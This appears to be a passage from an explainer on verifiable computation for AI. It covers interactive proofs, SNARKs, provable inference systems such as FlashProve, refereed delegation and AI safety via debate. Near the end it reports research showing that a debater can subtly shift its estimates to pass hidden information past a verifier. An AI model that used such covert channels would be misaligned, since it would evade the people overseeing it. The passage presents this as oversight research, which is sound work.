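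soundness error ≤ v·d/|F|.

In the example, this error bound is 3 × 3/101, or about 9 per cent. Since x2 and x3 appear only to the first power, a tighter bound is (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5 per cent. Practical systems use much larger fields, often with 2^128 elements or more. With 40 variables of degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the error is below 2^−121. The prover sends 40 messages of four numbers each, or 2,560 bytes, for a sum of about a trillion terms. The verifier checks these messages and computes g at one point.

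### IP = PSPACE

Lund and colleagues used the protocol to count the ways of making a logical formula true. The formula becomes a polynomial when 1 stands for true, 0 for false, yz for "y and z", 1 − y for "not y", and y + z − yz for "y or z". The polynomial equals 1 for every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the rest, so its sum over all assignments is the number of such assignments. A prover can thus show that a formula has no solution, another kind of statement for which nobody knows short certificates in general.

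Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, reusing the same memory each time, and calculate the best prover's chance of success. The problems with interactive proofs are therefore exactly those in PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE.

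The theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's work. To count the solutions of a formula with 100 variables, the prover in this protocol must process 2^100 assignments, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion assignments per second. A ledger operator or an AI company cannot use a protocol that requires an unlimited prover, even to prove a true statement.

### The GKR protocol

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found an interactive proof in which a real computer could act as the prover. *Delegating Computation* (2017) is the full version of that work. The protocol, known as GKR, applies to a computation written as a layered arithmetic circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in time nearly linear in the length of the input.

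Thaler gives a circuit with the inputs 3, 2, 3 and 1. The middle layer multiplies some of these together to get 9, 4, 6 and 1, and the top layer multiplies 9 by 4 and 6 by 1 to output 36 and 6. In GKR, the verifier checks the outputs by turning a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until it reaches the inputs, which it knows. Recomputing every gate would be as much work as running the circuit.

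Each layer first has to become a polynomial. Label the four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The only polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that takes the values 3, 2, 3 and 1 at these points is 3 − x2 − x1x2. It can also be evaluated at points that are not labels, such as (5, 7), which makes random checks effective. If someone changes the last input from 1 to 2, the polynomial becomes 3 − x2. The two polynomials agree only where x1 or x2 is 0, which is under 2 per cent of all points when p = 101. A check at one random point is therefore very likely to detect a change to a single number.

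Let U_i be the polynomial for layer i, with layer 0 at the top. The protocol rests on the equation

U_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z, b, c)·(U_{i+1}(b) + U_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c)·U_{i+1}(b)·U_{i+1}(c) ],

where b and c run over all the gate labels in layer i + 1. The polynomials add_i and mult_i describe the wiring. If z is the label of a gate that adds the values of gates b and c, then add_i(z, b, c) = 1, and for every other pair it is 0. The polynomial mult_i does the same for multiplication. When z is a gate's label, all but one of the terms vanish, and the equation simply gives the gate's value. Because both sides are polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable of z, the equation also holds at every other point.

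The right-hand side is a sum over combinations of 0s and 1s, so the parties can run the sum-check protocol on it. The verifier needs no information about the layer's values until the last step, when it must evaluate the expression at one random point. To do this, it asks the prover for the values of U_{i+1} at two points, b* and c*.

The verifier merges the two claims into one so that the number of claims doesn't double at every layer. It takes the line through b* and c*, and the prover sends a one-variable polynomial that it claims gives the values of U_{i+1} along that line. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches the two claimed values at b* and c*, then picks a random point on the line. The prover must justify the polynomial's value at that point in the next sum-check. At the bottom layer, the verifier itself computes the value from the inputs.

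For a circuit with N gates and h layers, communication grows in proportion to h·log N. If N is about a billion and h is 100, the parties run at most 60 rounds of sum-check per layer. The prover sends at most about 340 kilobytes, and the soundness error in a field of 2^128 elements is below 2^−113. The number of exchanges is also a drawback, since roughly 6,000 of them at 50 milliseconds each would take about five minutes.

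The prover in the original protocol ran in polynomial time, but in some versions its work grew as N^4. Later researchers reduced this to N log N and then to a constant multiple of N. In 2013, Walfish and Blumberg reported that for some types of computation the prover took 10 to 100 times as long as running the program.

Matrix multiplication has a specialised protocol with much less overhead. The prover multiplies the matrices with any algorithm and then does about n^2 further steps, which in practice can add a fraction of a percent to its running time. It also doesn't have to send the product C. If the verifier needs only a number that depends on C, such as the number of triangles in a network, the two exchange a few numbers in each of about log n rounds, whereas Freivalds' test could require sending terabytes.

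GKR is a poor fit for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because the verifier's work grows with h. No interactive proof can avoid this entirely. If a verifier runs in time t, a computer can decide the same statements with memory polynomial in t and the input length, so problems that need a great deal of memory cannot have very fast verifiers. The early implementations that Walfish and Blumberg surveyed also needed circuits made of similar parallel blocks, and could not handle comparisons such as "less than". Many AI models make such comparisons constantly, for example when they replace negative numbers with zero. Other systems of that period handled comparisons by having the prover supply extra values for each one.

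### Who is convinced, and what they must know

An interactive proof convinces only a party that knows the questions were unpredictable. Thaler imagines that Peggy proves a statement to Victor, who then shows Tammy a transcript of the conversation. Tammy has no reason to believe the statement unless she trusts Victor, since he and Peggy could have agreed on the questions in advance. To fake a proof that the sum is 13, Peggy only needs to know that Victor's first choice will be 0. She sends 8X^3 + 3X + 1 and answers honestly from then on, and every check in the transcript passes.

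A ledger operator with a million customers would therefore have to run the protocol separately with each one, or the customers would have to trust whoever asked the questions. Provers can avoid this interaction by deriving each question from a hash of their earlier messages, but soundness then depends on the hash function. Researchers have found an attack on one way of applying this method to GKR.

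In the last step of GKR, the verifier has to evaluate the input's polynomial at a random point, so it must have read the input, but it needn't have kept it. A business that uploads its records to a cloud provider can choose a secret random point beforehand and update the polynomial's value at that point as it uploads each record. It can then delete the records and store only the point and the value, which take up a few hundred bytes. But the business reveals the point to the provider during the proof, so each further proof about the same records requires a new secret point, prepared while the business still has the data.

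The verifier must also know the circuit well enough to evaluate add_i and mult_i at a random point. It can do this quickly if the wiring follows a regular pattern, as it does for matrix multiplication. With irregular wiring, this step can take as long as running the circuit. Because the wiring doesn't depend on the input, a verifier that expects to check the same circuit many times can do some of this work in advance.

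For the AI company's claim, the weights are part of the input. An auditor who has them could use GKR to check a reply without running the model, if the model used exact arithmetic. The auditor would still have to go through all the weights once, much as the model does for each token. GKR would therefore save little work on a reply of a few tokens, but much more on a long reply or a batch of replies.

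A customer doesn't have the model's weights, so W has to be a witness instead of part of the input. According to ZKProof (2020), for statements with a witness, sum-check alone gives a proof that is not substantially shorter than the witness, and there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can do better in general. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the customer would have to receive about a terabyte of data, and the protocol would not keep the weights secret. Cryptographers avoid both problems by combining sum-check with commitments, which gives an argument instead of a proof.

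## Succinct arguments and zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose an AI company could attach to each reply a file showing that the reply came from the model behind the commitment c. A customer could check the file on a laptop, without seeing any weights or asking the company anything, and forward it to a stranger, who could check it too. With replay or an interactive proof, everyone else has to trust the auditor who reran the model or the verifier who questioned the prover. A ledger operator with a million customers could publish one such file for all of them.

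By the mid-1990s, cryptographers had worked out in principle how to make these files. Their method starts from a proof that is much too long to send.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A plain record of a computation is slow to check because a single wrong step could be anywhere in it. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, encodes the record so that one wrong step causes errors almost everywhere. A verifier who reads a few random places will probably find an error.

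Take a program that starts with 2 and squares it twice, so that its record is 2, 4, 16. The prover finds the polynomial that takes these values at x = 0, 1 and 2:

f(x) = 5x^2 − 3x + 2.

Each number is the square of the one before it if f(x + 1) − f(x)^2 equals 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. A polynomial is 0 at both points exactly when it is a multiple of x(x − 1), so the prover divides and obtains a polynomial q with

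f(x + 1) − f(x)^2 = x(x − 1)·q(x).

Here q(x) = −25x^2 + 5x − 19. The PCP consists of two tables listing the values of f and q at every point of a finite field. As in the sum-check example, the field is the numbers from 0 to 100, with results wrapping round at 101. The verifier picks a random x and looks up f(x), f(x + 1) and q(x). At x = 3 these are 38, 70 and 74, and both sides of the equation equal 40.

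Suppose the prover claims that the program ended at 18. Its polynomial must pass through 2, 4 and 18, so at x = 1 the left side is 18 − 16 = 2, while the right side is 0 whatever q is. The two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 4, so they agree at no more than 4 of the 101 points. The verifier therefore detects the false step at 96 per cent or more of the points it could choose.

For a run of a million steps, the degree rises to about two million. If each table has 2^24 entries (about 17 million), a false record passes one check with probability at most about 1/8, and all 40 independent checks with probability at most about 2^−120. The 40 checks use only 120 entries in total.

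The verifier must also confirm that the record starts from the right input and ends at the claimed output, which it can do with the same division trick. It also needs to check that the tables come from low-degree polynomials, because otherwise a prover could fill the first table with anything and choose each entry of the second to make the equation hold. A low-degree test, which reads more entries, rules this out.

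In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues proved that every true statement in NP has a PCP that the verifier can check by reading only a fixed number of bits, however long the ordinary certificate is. The PCP is at most polynomially longer than the certificate, and a false statement passes with probability at most 1/2.

A PCP alone doesn't help a customer with a phone. It is longer than the record it encodes, so the customer would have to download more data than the record itself contains. If the prover kept the PCP and answered questions about it, the prover could invent each entry after seeing the question.

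### Kilian's argument

Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a Merkle tree:

1. The prover writes out the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over its entries and sends the root.
2. The verifier picks random positions and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover sends the entries at those positions, each with its branch.
4. The verifier checks the branches against the root, then checks the entries as it would in the PCP.

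The root fixes every entry before the prover learns which ones it must reveal. In a tree over 2^24 entries, each branch has 24 hashes totaling 768 bytes, so the branches for 120 entries take about 92 kilobytes, plus whatever the low-degree test adds. A longer computation increases the proof size only slightly.

Kilian's protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A prover that could find collisions in the hash function could open the same position to different values, choosing each one to fit the verifier's question. The protocol is therefore an argument rather than a proof in the strict sense. A better design is unlikely to avoid this, because there are limits on how short a strict proof can be.

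### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Kilian's verifier still has to take part by sending random questions. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had already found a way round this in 1986, while designing a scheme for identification and signatures. The prover computes the questions itself, as

questions = Hash(statement, root).

Anyone can recompute this hash and confirm that the prover answered the right questions. If the prover changes one entry of the PCP to suit a question, the root changes, which changes all the questions. Silvio Micali applied this idea to Kilian's argument in 1994 and obtained a single file that anyone can check. In a protocol with several rounds, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far to get each new question.

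With Fiat–Shamir, a dishonest prover can try one root after another on its own machine and publish only the attempt that works. In an interactive proof, the verifier would notice a billion failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−40, the prover needs about a trillion attempts on average, which is within reach of ordinary hardware. Designers of non-interactive systems therefore usually aim for a success probability of about 2^−128 per attempt.

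Soundness now also depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random questions, which collision resistance alone does not guarantee. The usual security analysis replaces the hash with an idealised random function. The attack on one use of Fiat–Shamir with GKR exploits the difference between that function and a real program.

### SNARKs

A file of this kind is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that it is short and takes much less work to check than the computation it covers takes to run. Most current SNARKs replace the single PCP with an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover commits to a series of long strings over several rounds and answers random questions about each. Sum-check fits this format well, and the prover no longer has to write out one enormous table.

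The interactive part and the commitment scheme are largely independent choices (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), so the same sum-check prover can use very different commitments. Some designs commit with elliptic curves, and their smallest proofs are under 200 bytes. These designs are insecure if someone can solve certain algebraic problems, which a large quantum computer could. Several also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret random number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept it could prove false statements. Hash-based designs need no such secret and probably resist quantum computers, but their proofs are hundreds of kilobytes or more.

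A ledger's operator can prove that a batch of transactions leads from root S to root S′. Because checking a SNARK is a short computation, the next proof can include that check. It then proves that a valid proof exists for root S and that the new batch turns S into S′. Repeating this gives one proof for the whole history since the first block. Someone with a phone can then have nearly the same assurance about the latest root as the owner of a full node, without rerunning the transactions. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses the same nesting for the layers of an AI model, DeepSeek, and obtains proofs of constant size.

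### Knowledge without disclosure

The "knowledge" in the name means that the prover must know a witness, as Alice had to know her password. Alice also wants to show that she knows the password without revealing it. Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol lets a prover do this for a secret exponent.

This example uses arithmetic modulo 23. The powers of g = 2 repeat after 11 values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1), so exponents are taken modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and its public value is h = 2^7 mod 23 = 13.

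1. The prover picks a random number k, here 3, and sends the commitment a = 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e between 0 and 10, here 5.
3. The prover sends the response z = k + e·x = 3 + 35 = 38, which wraps round to 5.

The verifier accepts if g^z = a·h^e modulo 23. The left side is 2^5 = 32, which reduces to 9. On the right side, 13^5 reduces to 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also reduces to 9.

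Anyone able to answer two challenges after the same commitment could calculate x, so a prover that does not know x can prepare for at most one challenge in 11. Suppose the prover is reset to the moment after it sent the 8 and given the challenge 2 instead of 5. Its response would be 3 + 14 = 17, which wraps round to 6. The challenges differ by 3 and the responses by 5 − 6 = −1, so 3x = −1. With exponents wrapping at 11, the only solution is x = 7. Cryptographers call this resetting procedure an extractor, and a system that has one is knowledge-sound. With only 11 exponents, anyone could find x by trying them all, but groups used in practice have around 2^256 elements, so guessing is hopeless.

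A similar test for zero-knowledge is to try to produce the conversation without the secret. A simulator picks the challenge and response first, say e = 4 and z = 10, and then solves for the commitment a. It needs a·13^4 = 2^10, or a·18 = 12, so a = 16. The conversation (16, 4, 10) passes the verifier's check, although the simulator never used the secret, 7.

The honest prover can produce 121 conversations, one for each choice of k and e, all equally likely. The simulator produces the same 121, also with equal probability. A verifier that picks its challenges at random therefore receives only what it could have generated by itself. The simulator does not help a cheating prover, who must send the commitment before learning the challenge.

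The analysis must be more careful if the verifier chooses its challenge based on the commitment. Fiat–Shamir removes that choice by using a hash to generate the challenge. If the prover hashes a message along with the commitment, the result is a Schnorr signature, which Bitcoin has accepted since 2021.

SNARKs extend both properties to secrets as large as a model's weights. With knowledge soundness, a company whose proofs pass must possess weights that match c. To add zero-knowledge, the prover has to hide the entries it opens. In the squaring example, it can add to f a random polynomial multiplied by x(x − 1)(x − 2). This keeps the values at 0, 1 and 2 the same but makes the values elsewhere random. The verifier then learns nothing about the record, provided it looks only at those other points and the added polynomial has enough random coefficients. The overhead of hiding the witness can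 be small. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, gives a figure of about 3 per cent for VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to hash-based systems.

### Turning a model into equations

Most of the computation in proving an AI reply comes from other steps. The company first has to express the model as equations over a finite field, which requires rounding its weights and intermediate values to whole numbers. Sum-check then handles the matrix multiplications. Some operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are awkward to write as sums and products. Xia and colleagues describe the current solution, using a lookup table of all valid input–output pairs. The table for replacing negative numbers with zero needs only 256 rows for 8-bit numbers, one for each possible value.

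The prover must show that every pair it used is in the table. One common method condenses each pair into a single number and checks, at a random X, that

1/(X − a_1) + … + 1/(X − a_n) = m_1/(X − t_1) + … + m_k/(X − t_k).

The numbers a_i stand for the pairs that the computation used, t_j for the rows of the table, and m_j for the number of times the computation used row j. If some a_i is not in the table, the left side contains a term that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every X.

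Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving takes so much longer than running the model:

- **Arithmetic.** AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Field elements have between 31 and about 256 bits, and until recently provers left the fastest parts of these chips unused.
- **Size of the witness.** The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, one prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fitted on one chip only by processing the layers in turn.
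- **Commitments.** The prover must encode and hash the data, or process it with elliptic curves. Committing to one polynomial with 2^28 coefficients and proving statements about it took 463 seconds on a server.
- **Data movement.** When the data exceeds the chip's memory, the prover has to move it out and load it again later.

Their measurements also suggest that a prover can save work per token by handling long inputs, or many requests together. In fine-tuning, opening the commitment to the fixed weights took nearly the same amount of work for inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens. Training remains harder to prove than inference, since proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

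### From zkLLM to DeepProve

In 2024, zkLLM produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. Xia and colleagues count this as a proof of a whole pass, while *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as work on specific components such as softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

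A proof of one pass establishes one next token. To cover a reply of 200 tokens, a prover could repeat the procedure 200 times, each time over a slightly longer text. DeepProve instead proves that the finished sequence is correct, without regenerating it token by token. A verifier who replays a known reply in one pass saves time in much the same way.

DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 for a small version of Gemma 3 (270 million), and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines. These are complete proofs of generated text, but the models are very small.

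By August 2026 the start-up Attestable was reporting 53 tokens per second on a single GPU for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than a hundred times larger. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company called these results alpha, and the system rounded matrix multiplications to whole numbers and accepted at most about 16,000 tokens.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for still larger models. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that users cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has altered the output. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a similar problem for outside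 evaluators, who cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve is a zero-knowledge SNARK that uses hash functions to turn an interactive oracle proof into a non-interactive one. The proof hides the model's weights and intermediate values but not its architecture. Machine-checked proofs support one of FlashProve's two checkers.

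The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts. A router sends each token to one expert and to a block that all tokens share, so each token uses only about 17 billion parameters. The prover's work grows with that smaller number, but the prover must also prove that the router chose the right expert, without revealing which one.

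孙 (2026) gives the fullest account of the tests, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. On one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, proving a single request with a 1,024-token window took 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second. Proving a batch of 24 requests took 223 seconds, which raised the rate to 110 tokens per second because requests in a batch share the work of checking the committed weights. Razzaq gives 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, but according to FlashProve's documentation, that size is unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

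Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, which is large for a page or two of text but small compared with the roughly 232 gigabytes of weights. Pogorelec reports that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, with no GPU. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, a one-time setup that covers roughly 16 million requests, and each customer downloads a little over 6 megabytes once.

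*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model, produced by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so its speed is not directly comparable with FlashProve's. However, its proof filled 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times as much as FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check.

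| System | Model tested | Tokens proved per second | Prover's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | one A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | one server, no GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | one server, no GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | one H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | 110 in batches of 24 | one H100 GPU |

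The rates in the table do not all measure the same thing. FlashProve's 110 tokens per second includes every token in the window, most of which may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, so the GPU checked 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. The team also ran a test that checked every token of the reply, and 孙 reports no measurable increase in proving time. In that test, the rate for reply tokens alone was 39.1 per second.

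Three other restrictions separate these tests from an ordinary AI service. The prover used a whole-number version of the model, made from publicly available 4-bit weights. If a company served replies with floating-point arithmetic, some honest replies could fail, as in exact replay. A token also passed only if it was the model's highest-scoring choice, whereas many services choose tokens partly by chance. The prompt and reply together could not exceed 1,024 tokens, and many hidden instructions alone are longer than that.

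Proving a batch of 24 requests reportedly took about 72 times as much GPU time as the program vLLM needed to read the same tokens in a single pass, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Writing a reply token by token takes longer than reading one, so the multiple would be lower for a service that mostly writes. It is still far too high for a company to prove everything it serves, and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

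Methods with weaker guarantees require less computation. For a single pass of Llama-2-7B, Pal and colleagues found that one of their protocols was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method they knew of. They published this comparison nine months before FlashProve appeared, so the difference may now be smaller.

A company could also prove only a random sample of its replies. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add between 7 and 9 per cent to the GPU time for reading the same tokens. As with replay, 300 random checks would very probably expose a company that used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its replies. One H100 could produce 300 proofs in about 48 minutes. The company would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones it must prove, and customers would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

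FlashProve lets the provider send a reply first and produce the proof afterwards on separate hardware, so users don't have to wait for it. But if an attacker has inserted malicious code into a reply, a customer may run it several minutes before the missing proof reveals the attack, even if the company's policy is to prove every reply.

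## Provers who dispute each other's answers

Running a computation twice takes far less work than proving it. A customer can give the same task to two independent providers and accept the answer if both agree. If they disagree, the customer has to find out who is wrong without redoing the task. Proponents argue that the providers can do most of that work, because an honest provider can point to the other's mistake and the customer only has to check that point. This approach needs only one honest provider, whereas a majority vote is reliable only if most providers are honest.

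### Refereed delegation

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum worked out this method, known as refereed delegation. As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde*, it relies on the fact that two provers who start from the same state and end with different outputs must have begun some step in the same state and finished it in different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, and the verifier, or referee, can find out who by running that step.

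Take a program that starts with 3 and doubles it eight times, with results wrapping round at 101. Two provers report different outputs, 61 and 57:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover A | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 91 | 81 | 61 |
| Prover B | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 90 | 79 | 57 |

The referee asks both provers for the state after step 4. Both answer 48, so the dispute lies in the second half. For the state after step 6, A answers 91 and B answers 90. Both answer 96 for the state after step 5, so the dispute is over step 6. The referee doubles 96 and gets 91, which matches A's answer, so it rejects B's output.

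This procedure is called bisection because each question halves the disputed stretch. A computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, takes 40 rounds, after which the referee checks a single step. Real states are too large to send, so the provers commit to them with 32-byte hashes, which total 2,560 bytes over 40 rounds. To check the disputed step, the referee needs only the parts of the last agreed state that the step uses, each with its Merkle branch.

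B gains nothing by making up states as the questions arrive. Whatever B answers, the referee keeps a stretch of the computation whose starting state both provers accept and whose final state they dispute. If A is honest, the starting state is correct and B's final state is wrong, even when only one step remains. The referee therefore doesn't need random questions, and B can win with a false answer only by finding a collision in the hash function.

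### Checking a balance by bisection

*Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) uses bisection to let a phone check a balance. Its protocol is for ledgers that order transactions without checking them and so contain no reliable state root.

The phone asks several full nodes for its balance and accepts the answer at once if they all agree. If they disagree, it uses the Merkle trees they have built, in which each entry pairs a transaction with the state root that follows it. An honest node compares its tree with its opponent's and directs the phone left or right at each level until it reaches the first entry that differs. The phone confirms that the transaction in that entry belongs at that place in the ledger, then runs it on the few records it touches, as in Buterin's method.

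In a test with 17 full nodes around the world, the phone downloaded about a dozen megabytes and finished in under 25 seconds. A full node would have downloaded hundreds of gigabytes. Optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results there, also rely on such disputes. Their users typically wait a week in case someone objects.

### Verde

Training an AI model takes far fewer than 2^40 steps, but each state is enormous. For a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the state once takes about 15 seconds, so hashing after every training step would be slow. Arun and colleagues' protocol, Verde, has each provider save only a few checkpoints. If the final weights differ, the referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the providers rerun the training between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until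 one training step remains. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the reruns add less than 6 per cent to the training, and the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, the reruns add about 1 per cent, but the checkpoints take up a few terabytes.

The providers then break the disputed training step into operators, such as single matrix multiplications, and send hashes of each one's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operator on which the providers differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the customer's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the operator that produced it, or asks for a Merkle branch from the starting checkpoint. The referee has to run the operator only if they disagree about its output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run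 the whole model.

Two honest providers with different chips could still dispute each other's answers because of rounding. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every chip. On an A100 GPU, it made inference 58 per cent slower for a model with 1 billion parameters and 98 per cent slower for one with 8 billion. Training the smaller model took 67 per cent longer on that GPU and 374 per cent longer on a less powerful one. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on a single GPU, while large models usually run on many GPUs in formats with fewer bits.

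Two providers running the 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps would together use about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times an ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. FlashProve, with an overhead of about 72 times, has since made Verde's advantage much smaller for inference, but the advantage is still large for training.

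As with replay, every provider needs the model's weights, so an AI company that keeps its weights secret would have to share them with a competitor or an auditor before anyone could dispute the model's replies.

### Debate

A dispute can end with a question that a human referee can answer, instead of a calculation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI models to argue against each other before a human judge, rewarding only the winner. In its example about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service, not weigh every possible destination. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a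 lie".

To see how much such a judge could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. If Alice alone supplies evidence x about a question q, H can check the statements in NP, which have the form "there is an x with H(q, x) = 1". If Bob can reply with y, the statement becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

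Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of moves, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. If the statement is true, Alice always has a move that keeps it true whatever Bob says next, and if it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false. So for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer if both sides play perfectly, even though the judge sees only one of exponentially many lines of argument.

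Counting primes is one such problem. There are 25 primes below 100. If Alice claims there are 26, she has to say how many are in each half of the range, for example 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 10, so he challenges that figure, and Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. Eventually she has to claim that a single number, such as 51, is prime, and the judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17. For the numbers up to 2^100, the debate would take about 100 rounds, and the judge would have to test only one number.

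Interactive proofs already cover all of PSPACE with one prover, so it may seem unnecessary to add an opponent. But sum-check needs a polynomial, and nobody can write down a person's judgement as one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that consult a black box, such as a person. With two competing provers, the judge has to consult the person only about the disputed step. (Some researchers still hope to manage with one prover: *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for computations of this kind.)

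### Doubly-efficient debate

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To count the primes up to 2^100, even an honest Alice would need an impractical amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself. Suppose the task takes T steps, some of which put a question of length l to a human judge. Their theorem for this case says that there is a debate in which

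- the honest prover's work grows as T log T,
- the verifier's work grows as l log T, and
- the number of human judgements is a constant that does not depend on T.

One debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation. The other, Bob, names a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks that step. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The verifier can also question separate copies of each debater that have not seen the rest of the conversation, a technique called cross-examination.

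Bob's objection greatly reduces how much the verifier has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that for a circuit with s logic gates, the verifier needs to read at most log2(s) + 3 bits. For a billion gates that is 33 bits, of which Bob uses 30 to name a gate and the other 3 give the gate's output and its two inputs.

The 2023 theorem also requires a person to give the same answer every time, which people don't always do. In a second version, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. For example, she might say that three quarters of reviewers would find a clear flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If Bob objects, the verifier asks reviewers, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

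Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so this version needs a further condition. If every probability changes by at most δ, the chance that the whole computation answers yes must change by less than K·δ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements then grows as K^2. K is large for a plan that passes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all favourable. If each judgement is certain to be favourable, the plan always passes, but if each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the plan passes only 37 per cent of the time. K is therefore at least 632 and K^2 at least about 400,000, so it would be easier to ask all 1,000 questions.

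With the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million samples of human judgement, even when K is 1. The theorem shows that this number does not grow with the task, but it does not show that collecting that many samples is practical.

The protocol also requires that Alice be able to write an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end, and that people's answers be right on average. It allows for random disagreement between reviewers, but if most of them share a misconception, the debate will confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem.

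Even when the verdict is correct, Alice can shift her estimates slightly up or down without losing, because the verifier accepts approximate answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that she can use these shifts to convey information on an unrelated matter, and that the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the other debater look for deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits how much Alice can convey but does not prevent it entirely.

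### Obfuscated arguments

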